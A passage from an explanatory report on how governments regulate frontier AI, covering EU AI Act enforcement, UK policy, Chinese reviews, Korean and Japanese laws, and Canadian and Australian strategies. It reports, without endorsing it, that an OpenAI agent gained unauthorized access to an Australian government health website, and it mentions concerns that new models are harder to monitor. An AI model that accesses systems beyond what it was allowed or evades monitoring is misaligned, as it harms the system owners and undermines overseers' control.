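A developer can sign the Code or prove another way that it meets the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing the Code went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but the Commission has to judge its compliance from evidence in whatever form Meta chooses.

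For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be €1.5 billion for a developer with €50 billion in turnover, while California's law allows at most $1 million per violation. Developers still do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

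So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. On August 24 its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had had, which ones affected the EU and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

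Uuk also summarizes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urge EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. The groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. California has the same problem, but the Commission has the legal power to check those declarations. It now needs enough skilled staff to verify a developer's compute figures and test results.

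While these powers were taking effect, the EU relaxed other parts of the same law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before duties would have begun for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys on August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the official reasons for the delay as late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

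The delay also suited the EU's economic interests. Lawmakers gave European banks, employers and manufacturers more time to meet the high-risk duties, but kept the frontier duties, which affect a handful of mostly foreign developers, on schedule. This is consistent with protecting domestic industry, though the missing standards would have been a problem in any case.

Since December 2, the Omnibus has also banned companies from offering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image tool that its developer never meant for this use. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that it applies if such images were a foreseeable result and the developer lacked adequate safeguards. Fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual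 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the frontier duties.

### The United Kingdom

Britain tests frontier models but has no law on them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the absence of a law to a policy that had taken shape by 2022. Existing regulators would govern the uses of AI in their own fields, and nobody would regulate the technology itself. After ChatGPT appeared late that year, the government set up a testing institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, but it still did not regulate how companies develop frontier models.

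Labour won the UK's 2024 election after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 the new government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the investor Matt Clifford, mostly about computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. The promised bill did not follow. Press reports at the time said ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration.

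Britain has some reason to be cautious about strict AI laws. Ritchie and colleagues observe that it lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. Developers might respond to a strict British law by launching elsewhere first, and a dispute over the law could damage the cooperation that gives UK AISI early access to their models. Testing those models gives Britain influence that its market alone would not. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks checking AI systems could also become a valuable export.

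Pressure for an AI law grew in Britain in 2026. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On October 22 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The business committee then listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the limits of voluntary testing, the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, inadequate means of redress, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

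The government's own plans are more modest. In October it was preparing "tweaks to legislation", according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluations. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which sets out these plans, does not mention a frontier AI bill.

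The British government has promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as energy and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a water company, the company would have to report it, but the agent's developer would have no such duty.

An international agreement would suit Britain better than acting alone, because developers could not avoid it by launching elsewhere. But agreement in the G20 is difficult because its members include the United States and China, which are rivals. Ritchie and colleagues propose a regulator for the most advanced AI development, which Britain could set up without those two countries. It would work from broad principles and could adapt as the technology changes. Developers might still avoid Britain, though this would probably be less likely if the regulator's demands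 resembled what they already do for the EU.

### China

China has developers that are months behind the American leaders. Unlike the EU, Britain and the United States, it also requires many AI services to pass a government review before the public can use them. Since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people has had to register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release.

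According to Zhang and colleagues, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to test for, including forbidden content and unfair commercial practices.

China's reviews of chatbots mostly look for harmful content and ordinary security problems, so a chatbot could pass them and still be good at helping someone plan a cyberattack. The 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the public in China. A developer can use an unreleased model internally without registering it, and people abroad can run a Chinese model themselves if its weights are published.

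The government's priorities explain much of this. The Communist Party treats control of information as essential to its rule, so chatbots that talk to millions of people were an immediate concern. It also wants businesses to adopt AI quickly. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Factories and laboratories that use AI only internally do not have to register, so the content rules barely slow their adoption of it.

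China's official plans cover the dangers of frontier AI, but mostly without binding duties. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the hazards to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi called for systems of "early risk warning and emergency response". A government standards committee has also published a voluntary safety framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its 2025 update made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

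Some official testing has begun. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, assessed 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, and to make each frontier developer maintain a policy on what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. China could introduce such tests quickly because companies already submit the services they offer to the public for assessment. But officials would have to decide what to do about open models, whose popularity abroad has been one of Chinese developers' main successes. Blocking the release of an open model that failed the tests would reduce China's influence abroad.

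### South Korea and Japan

South Korea wants its own frontier models and has passed binding rules for them. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The developer of a model above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea.

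The penalties are light. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $22,500, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in 14 seconds. A developer that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 22, 2027.

The ministry has more influence over the Korean teams that rely on it for chips than over American developers. But American developers are the most likely to pass the compute threshold first, so the act is weakest against the companies it is most likely to cover. The light penalties make sense for a government that wants to help its own companies catch up without driving foreign ones away.

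Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The act contains no penalties. Companies are to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give advice. The prime minister leads a headquarters of ministers that prepares a national AI plan, and the cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025.

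Japan's main worry was that too few people used AI. In a survey by its communications ministry for fiscal 2024, about 27 percent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69 percent in the United States and 81 percent in China. Strict rules on frontier models would have done little to increase use. Japan's AI law has no fines, but it may still influence Japanese companies, which often follow informal advice from ministries. It is less clear that foreign developers would follow advice they disliked.

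### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia both depend on foreign frontier models, and both consulted the public before writing their strategies. By late 2026 Australia was planning mandatory duties for frontier developers, while Canada was not.

Canada's earlier attempt at a general AI law lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. That October, the government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new strategy, and more than 11,000 people did. Many asked for stronger rules on privacy, transparency and accountability. Civil society groups thought the deadline was too short and organized their own consultation.

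Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's national AI strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026. It aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). The government presents safety mainly as a way to increase adoption. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) states, "Trust makes adoption possible." The strategy promises new laws on privacy and online safety, including protections for chatbot users, and a certificate to help customers recognize trustworthy AI products.

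None of these measures would require a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The Canadian AI Safety Institute will receive an extra $50 million to evaluate models and publish its methods and findings more openly. That is about 2 percent of the strategy's $2.3 billion, and a fourteenth of the $700 million it adds for access to computing power. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) notes that the government disclosed little about the planned regulation.

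Carney also made a safety argument for supporting Canadian companies. Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* reported him saying that a strong domestic industry matters because companies in Canada have to answer to Canadian law. This argument applies to companies that build products for Canadian banks or hospitals, but much less to frontier models, which Canadians will keep getting from foreign companies. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for those models.

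Australia proposed mandatory AI safety rules, then decided against them. After a 2023 consultation that drew about 500 submissions, the government concluded in January 2024 that existing laws did too little to prevent harm. That September it proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them. In December 2025 the government dropped them from its National AI Plan and chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

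In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government health website. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the government's new plan as its response to that breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on November 10 that frontier AI companies would have to meet "mandatory" safeguards to operate in Australia (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026).

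Companies would have to secure their models during development and use, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the safety institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that the government has not published a bill, a start date or any thresholds.

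The new plan only partly reverses the decision of December 2025. The 2024 guardrails would have covered many Australian businesses that use AI in high-risk settings, while the new duties would cover only frontier companies, all of them probably foreign. The government can therefore respond to the breach while placing almost no burden on its own industry.

Australia has about 28 million people, one-sixteenth as many as the EU, so it has more reason than the EU to fear that developers will avoid its market. It can reduce that risk by requiring what developers already do elsewhere. Most of the proposed duties resemble those in the EU and California, so a developer could reuse much of its work.

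Incident reporting may prove harder. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review of the breach, including that it consider strict deadlines for reporting misbehavior by AI agents and criminal law reform for serious misconduct. These two could conflict, because a company that fears prosecution may report as little as it can. The review also recommends exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses, but the law firm Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not limit how officials could use what companies tell them.

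### Strategies beyond the main AI powers

Two studies from the summer of 2026 compare strategies across many more countries. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had one. They excluded strategies that were not public or not in English and added updated versions, for a total of 74 national documents, plus regional strategies from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

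They read the documents once to compile a list of goals, approaches and principles, and again to record which of these appeared in each.

| What the strategy contains | Number of the 74 national strategies |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Legislation and regulation as an approach | Fewer than 30 |
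| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Nearly every government promises research support and ethical AI, but well under half plan to use legislation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments use ethical language in their strategies without the measures to carry it out. Their counts are consistent with that warning but cannot prove it, since a government may pass a law it didn't mention in its strategy. Similarly, the figure for national security is low because many countries cover it in separate documents.

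The method also counts a country that mentions ethics in one sentence the same as one that devotes a chapter to it or funds a testing institute. "Ethical use" mostly covers privacy, transparency and trust, so the 68 strategies contain little about dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The study ends with 2025 and misses later changes, including Australia's latest.

The World Internet Conference looked more directly at frontier AI. Its Chinese writing group assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31, 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking whether companies comply. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

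*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) found that African governments put development first. It rated AI strategies from 13 countries and the African Union on how much they emphasized development and how prominent safety was. Development rated high in all 14. Safety rated high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six, including those of Egypt, Senegal and Zambia.

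The two researchers also examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' public statements scored low. The ratings depend on the researchers' judgment, and their "safety" category is broad, covering ethics and governance as well as risk. Even within this broad category, they found that governments focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and gave little attention to the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable frontier models.

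One explanation is that AI safety is a luxury for governments that still have to provide electricity and basic healthcare. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree but argue that some of the harm has already happened. In Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. Iluobe and Selvan also think large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

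Lack of power over developers probably matters as well. Kenya can regulate how its banks use a foreign model, and its strategy treats the power of technology platforms as a problem. But it has no frontier developer to inspect, and an American company could easily do without its market. Its officials will learn how a new model behaves mainly from what the developer and foreign testing institutes choose to publish.
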